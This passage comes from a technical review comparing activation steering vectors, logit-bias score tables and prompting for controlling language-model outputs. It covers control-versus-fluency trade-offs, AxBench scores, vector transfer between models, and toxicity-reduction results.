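The same arithmetic applies to any logit bias proportional to a score, and may partly explain why DLM-SWAI repeated "for you" at high strengths. SWAI's constant bias multiplies the odds of all favoured tokens equally, so it can't make one crowd out another in this way.

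Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this rise and fall in 11 real models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They also proved that, in the simple model, any steering worsens predictions of ordinary text. For small α, the damage grows with α², so doubling α quadruples it. Tests on a million tokens of web text showed the same pattern for α near zero, which is a good reason to use the weakest steering that works.

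In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured control and usefulness separately. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one with the target attribute and one with its opposite. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures control, and their sum measures usefulness. For example, if steering changes the probabilities from 1% each to 1.2% for the target answer and 0.1% for its opposite, the target answer becomes 12 times as likely as the other, but their sum falls from 2% to 1.3%.

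Control grew steadily at low steering strengths and then levelled off, while usefulness was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues argue that strong steering produces activations unlike any the model had in training, so later layers process them badly. Their measure probably exaggerates the damage, because it counts every answer outside the pair as a failure, including good answers with different wording.

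### Comparisons with prompting

Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors with and without a system prompt, a general instruction placed before the conversation. The table shows the average probability Llama 2 13B assigned to the answer with the target behaviour, over 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour.

| Behaviour | No steering | Vector | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
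| Making things up | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Refusing requests | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Flattering the user | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The vector beat the prompt on four of the seven behaviours tested, and using both worked best on five. However, the vectors came from answer letters, and the test also asked for answer letters. GPT-4 and human readers both rated freely written text lower in quality when the steering strength was large.

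Prompting did much better in *AxBench*, a larger test of written answers by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). They steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0.

The researchers also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text. The last column gives the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

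| Method | Steering score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

The mean-difference vector was the best at detecting concepts but poor at steering, so a direction can identify a concept very well without making the model write about it sensibly. Models followed instructions less well at higher steering strengths, whichever steering method was used. Mean-difference vectors did better at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model.

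Later results suggest that the success of steering depends heavily on how researchers make the vectors. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions without labels, and someone then has to work out what each one represents. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) came close to LoRA's score on AxBench by using labelled examples to choose among these directions.

Xu and colleagues trained vectors to increase control while preserving usefulness. On ten AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 9B, their vectors scored 1.65 and LoRA trained in the same way scored 1.64. Mean-difference vectors scored 1.06 and the unsteered model scored 0.50. The comparison didn't include prompting. These scores aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because the unsteered model did better on these ten concepts than mean-difference vectors did on all 500.

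How well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average score of 90.8 for personality traits with steering vectors and 87.9 with a prompted Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. A vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but is a poor way to supply the facts needed to imitate someone. Politeness and reading level seem closer to personality traits than to imitation, although neither is the same as friendliness or intelligence.

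### Practical differences from logit steering

| | Logits with a score table | Activations with a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The logits, or a bias setting for a fixed list | The model's internal layers |
| Main choices | Strength and which tokens to favour | Strength, layer and token positions |
| Control signal | A list of tokens that people can read and edit | Thousands of numbers that are hard to interpret |
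| Syntax and meaning | Only through the choice of tokens | Later layers can respond to context |
| Typical side effects | Favoured words in the wrong places, unintended topics | Changed content, ignored instructions, repetition |
| Running cost | A lookup and an addition at each step | An addition at each steered layer and position |

Both methods take very little compute to run. Panickssery and colleagues could make a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, but choosing the layer and strength takes longer. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept.

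A vector is harder to check than a score table. Researchers usually interpret a vector by comparing it with each token's row in the output matrix. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) did this for vectors trained on school mathematics. The layer 30 vector matched linking words such as "because", and the layer 17 vector matched words about checking results. But the layer 2 vector matched programming terms, which have no obvious connection to mathematics. Later layers transform an early vector before it reaches the output, so its closest tokens may not be the ones it promotes.

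Vectors are also harder to reuse. A score table works on any model with the same tokenizer, but a vector depends on how one model's activations represent information. Sinii and colleagues moved sets of trained vectors between related models. Vectors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the improvement it got from its own vectors, while vectors moved the other way gave the base version only 28%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B worse than it was without steering.

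### Politeness and toxicity

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested 12 concepts, including "impolite". At very high steering strength, the most likely next words included "disrespectful", "rude", "insulting" and "stupid". Only "stupid" is typical of an impolite message, and the others describe impoliteness. SWAI's impolite table has words people use when being impolite, such as "why" and "not".

The examples used to make the vectors may explain this. The researchers asked a model to define each concept and then give examples, so some of the text was about impoliteness. Their judge also counted a concept as present if the text contained any related word, even if the text made no sense. A vector made from real polite and impolite requests would test style better.

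There is more evidence on toxicity, but it is still weak. Turner and colleagues used 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured the average Perspective score. PREADD, like FUDGE, adjusts logits, but it computes the adjustment by comparing the model's logits under different prompts.

| Method | Model | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | OPT 6.7B | 0.134 | 8.9 |
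| PREADD | OPT 6.7B | 0.122 | 56.6 |
| Activation Addition | OPT 6.7B | 0.112 | 13.8 |
| FUDGE | GPT-2 Medium | 0.128 | 22.1 |
| No steering | Llama 3 8B | 0.114 | 6.3 |
| Activation Addition | Llama 3 8B | 0.108 | 6.7 |

Activation Addition's apparent advantage over both logit methods is uncertain because Turner and colleagues took the results for PREADD, FUDGE and unsteered OPT from earlier papers. Perspective scores tended to fall as Jigsaw updated the service, so some of the 16% reduction on OPT may come from changes in scoring. On Llama 3, the reduction was only 5%. FUDGE also ran on a different, much smaller model, so its result can't be compared with the others.

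In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis, Diaconescu (2026) used contrastive vectors to bring the toxicity of Llama 3.1 8B's responses closer to that of responses people had preferred. On 100 prompts, the average distance fell by 31% at a strength of 0.3 and by 24% at 0.6, but only the second reduction was statistically significant. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 66.8% without steering and 67.4% at a strength of 0.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

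At a strength of 2, the text collapsed into repetition and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 48,581. The toxicity score was still about 8% closer to its target than without steering, because meaningless text is rarely toxic.

### The missing comparison

Diaconescu's reductions were larger than those Trache and Coroi got by steering logits with the same dataset. But the three theses used different prompts and calculated the distances differently, so their results don't show which method works best.

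Other comparisons have similar problems. DExperts beat PPLM on toxicity in the 2021 tests, but PPLM doesn't use a fixed vector. An and Han's score table beat activation steering, but they tested only a weak version of it, and only on diffusion models. An and colleagues didn't compare SWAI with activation steering.

A fair comparison of a score table and a steering vector would build both from the same labelled texts, tune them equally carefully and run them on the same left-to-right model. AxBench came close, but Wu and colleagues used word counts only to detect concepts and didn't try adding them to the logits. The word-count classifier detected concepts almost as well as the best vector, although a language model wrote the texts, which may have made the wording unusually easy to recognise.
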